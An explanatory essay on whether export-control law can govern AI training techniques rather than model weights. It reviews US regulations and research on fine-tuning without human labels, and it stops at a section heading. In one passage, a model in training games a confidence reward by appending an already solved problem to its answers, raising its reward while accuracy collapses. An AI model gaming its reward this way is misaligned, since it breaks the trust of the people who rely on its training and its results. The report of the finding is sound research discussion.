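# Can governments control AI training techniques, as opposed to model weights?

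## Training techniques, model weights and how export control works

A training technique is a procedure for training an AI model or for changing an existing model's behavior through further training. It may be described in a research paper, written as a short computer program, or known only to the engineers who use it. Governments that want to keep powerful AI from certain countries or people have mostly tried to control the chips that do the computing, the files that hold a finished model, and online access to models, rather than techniques. Their main tool has been export control law, which requires a company or person to get a government license before sending certain goods, software or information to foreign countries or foreign persons. Whether export controls can also cover a technique depends partly on what training involves and partly on how the law defines what it covers.

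### What training leaves behind

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine those probabilities. Before training, the weights are random and the output is meaningless.

Training corrects them in small steps. The training program feeds in a passage and compares the model's predictions with the word that actually follows. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word, so a model that gave it 50% has an error of 0.69 and a model that gave it 1% has an error of 4.6. The program then calculates, for every weight, how steeply the error would rise or fall with a small change in that weight, and makes an adjustment:

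new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

After this loop has run over trillions of words, on thousands of chips for weeks or months, the developer has a base model. It continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. To make it do so, the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on far less data and with a narrower aim. The developer can train the model on sample answers written by people, or have people rate the model's own answers and adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Annotation-free methods need no human labels or ratings. For instance, a program might check whether the model's code passes its tests and reward the model when it does. In distillation, the developer trains the model on answers from another, usually stronger, model.

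These methods differ mainly in where the error signal comes from. The loop that adjusts the weights is much the same in each, as is most of the code. The same script can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to comply with them, depending on the examples used. This makes it hard to write a legal definition of a dangerous training technique.

At the end of training, a developer has a file of weights and the procedure used to produce it. A model with 750 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1.5 terabytes, which takes about three hours and twenty minutes to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. A fine-tuning script may take up ten kilobytes, which is 150 million times smaller, and the same connection can transfer it in less than a thousandth of a second. The script can be this short because it uses public software libraries for the heavy mathematics. An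 engineer who understands it can rewrite it from memory on another continent, which nobody could do with 750 billion weights.

Techniques differ from weights in more than size, and some of the other differences make techniques easier to control. Anyone with enough chips can run stolen weights immediately, whereas using a technique requires a base model, data and computing power. A paper or script may also omit much of what made the method work, such as the mixture of data, the settings and the dozens of failed attempts. These details spread more slowly than the idea itself. Still, to protect a technique, a state has to restrict what people tell each other, whereas protecting weights means guarding a limited number of copies of a large file.

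### Lists and licenses

No world authority runs export control. For goods with both civilian and military uses, the closest equivalent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees on common control lists by consensus, according to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The agreement is politically binding, and each member applies the lists through its own national law.

The United States controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations. American rules matter most for AI because the companies with the strongest models are American.

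Export control centers on the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, including computers, telecommunications and propulsion systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* divides each category into five groups: equipment, testing and production gear, materials, software, and technology. The list can therefore cover code and know-how as well as machines. An exporter first determines whether an item falls under the regulations, then whether it matches a list entry. Whether a matching item needs a license also depends on its destination, recipient and intended use.

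The government can write a new entry where none exists. The 2018 act authorizes interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and BIS has a temporary category for items it wants to restrict before settling on a permanent entry.

"Software" and "technology" have narrower meanings in export control than in ordinary speech. Software is a collection of programs fixed in some tangible medium, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out, directly or after conversion. Technology is the information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item, in almost any form, including formulas, diagrams, manuals and conversation. A training technique can therefore fall into both categories. The script that implements it is software, in the form of source code that people can read and edit. The paper that explains it,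 and the advice of a colleague who has used it, would be technology.

### The tests "required" and "specially designed"

The governing rule, reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, covers technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of items on the export control list. Even advanced technology is therefore controlled only if there is a listed item that it is required to develop, produce or use.

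"Required" technology is only the know-how "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a product is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production methods A, B and C together get a manufacturer to 399 MHz at most, and adding D and E raises the speed to 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required" technology, so A, B and C are not controlled, even though the manufacturer also needs them to make the product.

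A comparable AI case would be a list entry for models that score 80% or more on some test of hacking skill. The standard training loop, which every developer uses, would correspond to A, B and C, and a new fine-tuning step that raised a model's score from 75% to 85% would correspond to D. But AI performance also rises with the amount of data and computing power. If a developer could get the old methods past 80% by running them on three times as many chips, it would be hard to say that any technique was peculiarly responsible for the result. The 400 MHz example avoids this problem because there is a limit to what A, B and C can achieve, while training methods often have no known limit.

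A control-list entry can also define an item by its purpose instead of a numerical threshold. For a listed aircraft that is specially designed "for military use", any know-how peculiar to making it military counts as "required", however minor. An entry for models "for" some forbidden purpose would likewise cover trivial know-how that serves only that purpose, but not powerful know-how that serves every purpose. Most basic machine-learning algorithms are general-purpose in this way, so SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concludes that they would usually fail the "required" test.

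A second test, "specially designed", applies to software and components. Its first stage covers anything whose development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the listed performance, and also any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed product. The second stage releases some of these items. Software is released if, for example, it does the same job as software already in production for unlisted products, or if its makers developed it for general purposes with no particular product in mind. For some of these releases, including the one for general-purpose software, the maker needs documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts.

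BIS illustrates the first stage with a garage-door opener. One entry covers devices that set off explosive charges electrically. A garage-door opener sends a coded signal that triggers an action at a distance, so someone could use it for a bomb, but it falls outside the entry because its range is short and its coding is simpler than detonators usually need. By the same logic, a general training script would normally stay outside the controls even if someone could use it to build a forbidden model, provided that its developers kept records showing what they intended it for. Few university researchers who post code keep records for this purpose, but publishing the code is a simpler way to put it outside the controls and is usually available to them, as described below.

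### Exports with no shipment

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), an export includes any transmission out of the United States "in any manner", which covers an email or an upload. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

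The companion definition, *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), is broad. A release can be a spoken or written exchange of technology or source code with a foreign person, or an inspection of an item that reveals either to them. Sharing a password that opens the information requires the same authorization as sharing the information.

If the Bureau of Industry and Security listed a fine-tuning technique as controlled technology, an engineer in California who sketched it on a whiteboard for a colleague with Chinese citizenship and a work visa would be exporting it to China. The bureau's *Deemed Exports* explains that the deemed export rule does not cover permanent residents or people with protected status, such as refugees, so sketching it for a colleague with a green card would not be an export. Universities, research institutions and computer companies are among the usual applicants for deemed export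 licenses.

Deemed export rules do not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program that a person can run but not easily read. This exception does little to exempt training techniques, because researchers generally write and share training scripts as source code, and a script is useful to a rival because it can be read.

On paper, then, export law can cover training techniques even though they are intangible, because its definitions include sharing them in conversation. Officials may never learn that such a conversation took place, however.

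### Catch-all controls and is-informed letters

Lists cover only items that someone thought of in advance. Catch-all controls can cover any item, depending on who will use it and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* is a typical one. It requires a license for any item under the regulations, listed or not, if the exporter knows that it is meant even in part for military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela or certain other countries. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

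The legal meaning of "knows" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness when an exporter deliberately avoids learning the facts. But a catch-all control still depends on some sign of who the recipient is, and a technique can pass through several innocent people before reaching that recipient.

A related set of rules applies to people instead of items. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), a US person needs a license for services, contracts or employment that they know will support certain end uses or end users, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and the military intelligence services of designated countries. "US person" covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United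 States. The phrase "will support" is broader than the earlier wording, "directly assist".

These controls apply even when the items involved are outside the regulations altogether. An American engineer who went to work for a listed foreign intelligence service and applied a fine-tuning method found in every textbook would, on the wording of the rule, still need a license, because the rule restricts the assistance rather than the method. The State Department similarly licenses military training and technical assistance to foreigners, and the Energy Department licenses assistance to foreign nuclear programs. American law therefore already restricts what experts may do for others, though only for a narrow set of purposes.

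These rules are all public, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also impose license requirements privately, through an is-informed letter. Its *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) describes the letter as an individual notice telling a company or university that it needs a license for specific items, recipients or activities. Each letter explains what it covers, how to apply and how BIS will judge applications. A recipient who goes ahead without the license commits the same violation as someone who ignores a published rule, and can face administrative or criminal penalties.

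Letters are attractive because they can bind their recipients immediately. By contrast, BIS published its 2021 rule on January 15 and put it into force on March 16, with a period for public comment in between. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a letter to restrict two of the AI company Anthropic's models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). But a letter binds only its recipient, which may be enough to control a chip that one company makes or weights on one company's servers. The government would have to identify all twenty laboratories to control a technique that twenty of them know.

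### What publication takes out of reach

The largest limit on these controls is the exemption for published information. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, unclassified technology and software fall outside the export regulations once the public can get them without restrictions on passing them on. A post on an open website is enough, as is a talk at a conference that the interested public can attend or a copy in an open library. Even before publication, an author may send a manuscript to co-authors, editors or conference organizers, at home or abroad, if the aim is to make it public on acceptance. The regulation lists algorithms among the things an author may send in this way.

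The publication exemption has two exceptions, one for certain encryption software and one for firearms. BIS added the second in 2020. Files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun or its frame now stay controlled even after someone posts them online. The exemption is therefore a choice by regulators, and they have narrowed it before. The firearms exception covers files that a machine can execute more or less directly, but not general knowledge of gunsmithing. A training script falls somewhere between the two, because it runs on a machine but a reader can also learn from it how the method works.

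The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts research results from export control if the researchers intend to publish them and have not agreed to keep them secret for commercial or national security reasons. The research can be in any field of science, engineering or mathematics where people ordinarily share such results. The results stay exempt if the researchers briefly delay publication to protect a patent. The exemption covers only what comes out of the research, so a company that gives a university controlled know-how for a project may still need a license.

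The American exemption depends on whether the research is open. The international lists have a narrower exemption for "basic scientific research", meaning work that seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and is not mainly directed at a specific practical aim. A paper on a cheaper way to fine-tune models has a practical aim, so outside the United States its author would probably rely on the general exemption for information in the public domain.

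Export control regulations can reach a research result that a company keeps proprietary, but not one that it posts on the internet. They can therefore help protect a secret that a laboratory already wants to keep. The ordinary rules give a government very little power over a laboratory that wants to publish, and to stop publication it would have to change those rules or find another legal basis.

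### Four tests of a meaningful control

No export control stops every transfer, but an imperfect one may still be worth having, so "meaningful" control of a training technique needs a standard short of perfection. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Comp. of Best Practice Documents* (2018) provides a partial standard for goods. It includes criteria, first adopted in 1994, for choosing which items to list: whether the item is available outside the member states, whether states can control its export effectively, and whether they can specify it clearly and objectively. Techniques can be judged by four tests, three of which are close to these criteria.

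It is hard to define a training technique in a rule without also covering ordinary research. A rule that describes the procedure tends to cover everyone, because harmless and harmful fine-tuning share most of their steps. A rule could instead target a purpose, such as removing a model's safeguards, but then the same script is legal or illegal depending on what its user intends. If the rule depends on the results, nobody knows whether it applies until the training is over.

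Export control breaches are harder to detect when they involve training techniques than when they involve goods or model weights. Customs officers can open a container, and a company can notice 1.5 terabytes of weights leaving its network, but a ten-kilobyte description of a technique looks like any other email. Proving a breach is harder still, because a prosecutor would have to show that a foreign laboratory using the same technique had received it, rather than read something similar or worked it out alone.

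**Delay** is how much later the targets get the technique than they would have without the rule. If a rival laboratory was six months from finding the method by itself, a perfectly enforced rule could gain at most six months, and a leak in the second month cuts the gain to two. The value of the delay depends on what happens during it. Two months may be plenty for software companies to repair a flaw that a new model can exploit, but may make almost no difference in a contest that runs for a decade.

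The **burden** test measures how much the rule burdens people other than its targets. The Wassenaar criteria have no counterpart to this test, perhaps because a license for a machine tool mostly burdens its seller and buyer. A control on a training technique also burdens people who are not exporting anything in the usual sense, including the laboratory that must check the nationality of everyone in a meeting, the student who cannot join a project, and the safety researcher who needs the method to find out how a model fails. Narrowing the definition of the technique reduces this burden but makes it easier for the targets to use a variant that the rule does not cover.

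## Experiments on retraining models without human labels

A training technique would be easier to control if it depended on something scarce and visible. Fine-tuning a chatbot once did, because it took large numbers of people to write and rate answers. Researchers have since found several ways to do without most of those people.

The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, begins with people comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. If the raters preferred answer A to answer B, training reduces this error:

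error = −log σ(score of A − score of B)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, so the error is small when A scores well above B. The language model then writes answers to many prompts, and the training program adjusts its weights to increase

average score − β × drift

Drift is how far the model's word probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets the size of the penalty for it. Without the penalty, training tends to produce odd text that the reward model overrates.

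Human ratings take a lot of work to collect. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) puts the human input to Meta's Llama 2 chat models at nearly 30,000 written demonstrations and 3 million preference ratings. An effort on that scale involves contractors and payrolls, so a government might notice it.

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method that replaces human ratings of harm with a model's judgments. People write a short list of principles, for example that the assistant should choose the less harmful answer. The model drafts answers to provocative prompts, criticizes each draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rewrites. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and the developer uses its choices to train a reward model. Bai and colleagues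 still used human ratings for helpfulness.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Mathematics problems usually have one final answer, which allows a simpler training signal. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common final answer as correct. Each response earned a reward of 1 if it ended in that answer and 0 otherwise. The reward function takes about a dozen lines of code.

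A standard training algorithm called GRPO then compares the responses to each question with one another:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose five of eight responses end in "12" and the other three end in something else. The average reward is 0.625, so each of the five gets an advantage of +0.77 and each of the three gets −1.29. Training then makes the five responses a little more probable and the other three a little less probable.

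Zuo and colleagues used eight Nvidia A100 chips and trained each model on the test questions without the answers. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B (7 billion parameters) rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 questions from an American mathematics competition. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly. The average for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose less, from 26.8% to 35.0%, and one model from the French company Mistral fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

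A model trained on its own votes can become more accurate than the votes it started with. A smaller Qwen model finished with an average accuracy more than 20 points above that of its initial majority vote. One reason is that the program takes a new vote as the model improves. The other is that an answer can be scored correctly even when the majority answer is wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the majority answer, even when that was wrong too, so they correctly received a reward of zero.

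This luck does not hold when many responses share the same mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer then earns rewards and takes a larger share of the vote in each round. It proposes checking candidate answers with external tools. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, drawing more responses only confirms the error. More responses do help when the vote missed the most probable answer by chance.

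### Rewarding confidence

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and many other tasks. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded the model's confidence instead. At each position in a response, their program compares the model's probabilities for the next word with a flat distribution that treats every word as equally likely:

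self-certainty = average over positions of KL(flat distribution ‖ model's probabilities)

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With a two-word vocabulary, a 50–50 split would score 0, a 90–10 split 0.51 and a 99–1 split 1.61. The rest of the procedure, including GRPO, was the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 competition problems, again using A100 chips. Each update covered 128 problems, with seven responses to each. For the larger model they compared three rewards:

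| Reward used in training | School math (GSM8K) | Competition math (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting code output (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training on confidence worked slightly less well than training on correct answers in mathematics, but better in programming, which the training data did not include. The smaller model's score on school mathematics rose from 0.2% to 71.1%. Much of that gain probably came from learning to give a readable answer, because before training the model responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

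A model can also exploit a confidence reward. When Zhao and colleagues measured confidence with a fixed copy of the original model, the model in training began appending an already solved problem to its answers after about 100 updates. This raised the reward while accuracy collapsed. Measuring confidence with the current version of the model prevented this behavior in their runs.

### Labels that fit together

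Wen and colleagues looked for labels that were consistent across a whole dataset. Their tasks were to judge whether a statement or solution was correct, or which of two answers was better. They scored a complete set of labels as follows:

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The first part is high when the model would predict each example's label after seeing the other examples with their labels. A set of labels that marks everything "true" would also be easy to predict, so the second part penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct. The number α sets the balance between the two parts.

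Labels for 2,000 examples can be combined in too many ways for a computer to try them all, so the algorithm searches for a set with a high score. It starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which stops it from settling too soon on a poor set. The search took two to four rounds per example. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels.

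The experiments used Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and 2,048 to 2,560 training examples per task. In checking solutions to school mathematics problems, retraining without human labels scored 77.0%, against 78.1% for training on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it scored 90.9%, against 92.0%. In judging which answer was more helpful and harmless, it scored 68.0%, against 65.5% for training on ratings from paid crowdworkers.

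Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran an experiment with a commercial model. They used the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 practice episodes. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. A different reward model graded the assistants, so the result is weaker evidence than a comparison judged by people. When each reward model was trained on 5,000 pairs, the one trained on human labels was more accurate.

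Wen and colleagues also built a task the method could not do. They defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, but did not tell the model this. The method did no better than chance, because nothing in the base model connects a poem's quality with the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that such methods work because they favor the labels with the shortest joint description according to the pretrained model. On this account, the procedure as a whole is only partly unsupervised, since the information comes from the text used in pretraining. People also still choose the questions, write the task description and check that the model has understood it.

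### Why the gains stop

These results come mostly from short runs. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when training continues. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 problems, using five rewards based on votes or confidence. At first, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote worked as well as rewarding correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Tuning the settings changed when this happened but almost never prevented it, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

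The mathematics of the reward explains much of this. In a simplified version of the training, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the drift penalty. With β at 1, an answer that starts with a probability of 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. He and colleagues proved that the probability approaches 100%, whether the answer is right or wrong, provided that the majority answer stays the same and each update raises its probability. When they trained the model on 25 problems separately, only three of its preferred answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the other 22 cases, training only raised the probability of the answer the model already preferred.

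Training remained stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. In one run, He and colleagues used 32 problems for which almost every majority vote was wrong, and the model's scores on other tests still improved. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes the effect of dataset size to the weights that different problems share. An update on one problem slightly changes the answers to all the others, and with enough problems these changes add up until the model often gives the same answer to everything. In a small model, Ding prevented the collapse by removing the shared direction of change and brought it back by restoring that direction.

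Later methods try to get more out of the same signals. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) compares responses at several levels of confidence instead of rewarding the average. He and colleagues were more hopeful about rewards that do not depend on the model's confidence. In a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, solutions are hard to find but easy to check. When the model checked its own solutions, accuracy kept improving without the usual collapse. Automatic tests of code or proofs do not depend on the model's confidence either, so they stay reliable as the model changes.

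### What a run costs

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, because the training program stores several extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. Low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. The method leaves each matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

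new matrix = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as W. The product BA has the same dimensions as W but can represent only fairly simple changes, which are often enough to redirect abilities a model already has. Wen and colleagues used rank 16 for their 70-billion-parameter model and trained all the weights of their 8-billion-parameter model. The file containing B and A is small and is useless without the matching base model.

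The computing bill is easy to estimate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word): two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 10 million tokens of training text, that comes to

6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10^17 operations

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish in 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes. At an assumed rental price of $7.19 per hour, the run would cost about $2.40. Low-rank adaptation reduces the number of operations somewhat further, because the program does not compute corrections for the frozen weights.

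Reinforcement learning costs more because the model must first write the text it learns from. Generating a token takes only two operations per weight, but chips do it inefficiently because they must generate each response one token at a time. Zuo and colleagues generated 64 responses per question and trained on 32 of them. At that ratio, 10 million tokens of training text require generating 20 million tokens. If the chip works at a tenth of its training speed while generating, generation takes two hours and 13 minutes and costs $16, nearly seven times as much as the training.

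Full experiments are larger. He and colleagues budgeted 7,000 tokens for each of eight responses to 17,000 problems, or about 950 million tokens per model. On the same assumptions, a model with 8 billion parameters would need 138 hours on one chip and cost just under $1,000. That excludes salaries and failed runs, and the cost grows in proportion to model size and training length. Still, a small university group can afford it, and a government that watches for large purchases of computing power would not notice it. Cheap fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards that developers build into open models.

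### Whether training adds ability

How much a rival gains from a cheap technique depends on whether the technique adds ability or only draws out ability the base model already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The paper studied reinforcement learning with rewards based on correct answers, which should be at least as informative as label-free rewards.

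The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another run, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

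A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one response reached the answer by valid reasoning.

A base model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128. Training may raise the 2% to 80%, which helps the user a lot, because they no longer have to find the good answer among more than a hundred bad ones. But the base model could already solve the problem. Distillation was the exception in these experiments, since a stronger model's answers let the student solve problems it could not solve before.

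*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding wrong or random answers can also improve a model's math scores. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct answers raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding only responses that matched a particular wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding responses at random raised it by 21.4. The same rewards did little for Llama models or for OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also tried the majority-vote method of Zuo and colleagues on several model families and often found no gain outside Qwen. This partly conflicts with the results of Zuo and colleagues, who reported gains on Llama, although smaller ones than on Qwen.

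A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have another source. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping in the GRPO algorithm, which limits how far a single update can change a probability. They argue that clipping favors whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% of the time when it did not. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of responses containing code from 65% to over 90%.

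Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on the MATH-500 test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's rate fell to zero on a benchmark released after the model. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, on which random rewards gave no reliable improvement and reversed rewards made the model worse. Correct rewards improved it beyond the best that its base version could do. These results undermine the strangest finding of Shao and colleagues, but the gain from correct rewards also counts against the view that reinforcement learning never adds anything.

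*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that spurious rewards switch Qwen models from reasoning to recalling stored answers. *Mirage or Method?* (2025), however, reports that such rewards can also help a Llama model on two kinds of task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, adds a third possible explanation, the general strength of the model, but treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

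Whichever explanation is right, the outcome depends heavily on the base model. The cleanest evidence is in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which compares versions of a model saved at successive stages of its original training. Early versions barely improved under any reward. Later versions improved with correct rewards, and with still later versions, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. He and colleagues found a similar dependence across seven models from three families. Models that could train longer on their own majority votes before collapsing gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers.

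Several researchers have disputed the stronger claim that reinforcement learning cannot extend a model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to the standard training procedure. If every response to a problem is wrong, every reward is zero, so no response has an advantage over the others and the model learns nothing from the problem. A curriculum that builds from easier problems to hard ones could avoid this.

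Reinforcement learning can also help models combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning helped the models learn the combination. *Select and Improve* (2026), however, reports that this depended on what models had already seen. Models that had seen examples of two-step chains learned through reinforcement learning to handle chains of three to five steps. Models that knew the individual steps but had seen no chains did not improve.

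On balance, training without human labels can build new abilities by combining simpler skills, but the base model must already have those skills. The evidence comes mainly from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and from training runs that are tiny compared with those at leading companies. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would eventually take a model beyond the abilities of its base version, so their result does not establish a limit on what a large laboratory can do.

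A laboratory with a weak base model would therefore gain little from one of these scripts. A laboratory with a strong one would gain more, but it could choose among several rewards that reach similar scores. Zuo, Zhao and their colleagues have also posted their code online, where the publication exemption applies. The "required" test in export law would be hard to meet too, because random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers on one Qwen model. The gains come mostly from the base model, and the Qwen and Llama models in these experiments are free to download.

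## How fast techniques spread and what it takes to keep them secret

The leading AI companies publish much less about their techniques than the researchers who ran those experiments did. How much a government gains by helping to keep a technique secret depends on how much the technique saves and how soon someone else finds it.

### How much a lead in methods is worth

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed for a fixed result. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation of this form:

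error = E + A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. "Effective" means that each parameter and each word of training text counts for more in later years, because developers have learned to use them better. On this measure, the computing power needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

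The halving time gives a rough value for a secret:

advantage in computing power = 2^(lead in months ÷ 8)

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, an 18-month lead in techniques is equivalent to having about 4.8 (2^2.25) times as many chips. A laboratory with 10,000 chips and the newest methods could then match a rival with 48,000 of the same chips and methods 18 months old. The factor would be 2.4 if the halving time were 14 months and 12 if it were five. These figures assume that the laboratory kept every improvement from those 18 months to itself, and a single technique is usually worth far less.

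In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where the gains had come from. They put the total gain implied by Ho and colleagues at about 22,000-fold. They then took a small transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time to see how much more computing power it needed. Most components reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer from the older LSTM design, together accounted for a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76, which is 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain.

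Most of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to 2023 computing budgets gave a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing a budget between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7, and smaller improvements brought the total to 3,360. In very small experiments, algorithmic progress over the decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware.

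The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. The researchers also concede that better tuning might have helped the LSTM. Ho and colleagues had looked for the same dependence on scale in their historical data and found little sign of it. Still, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has been greater at large scale, and models an extreme case in which a better algorithm brings no further benefit until its owner has enough computing power to use it.

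If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a leaked training method is worth most to a rival that already has many chips, so chip restrictions also reduce the value of leaks. The methods behind both of the large gains they identified have been public for years. But their results do not cover fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning methods described earlier work on small budgets.

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than the computing needed for training. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. These figures also reflect cheaper chips and competition between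 sellers, so they overstate what better techniques contribute. They still suggest that a control based on cost weakens quickly. At 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

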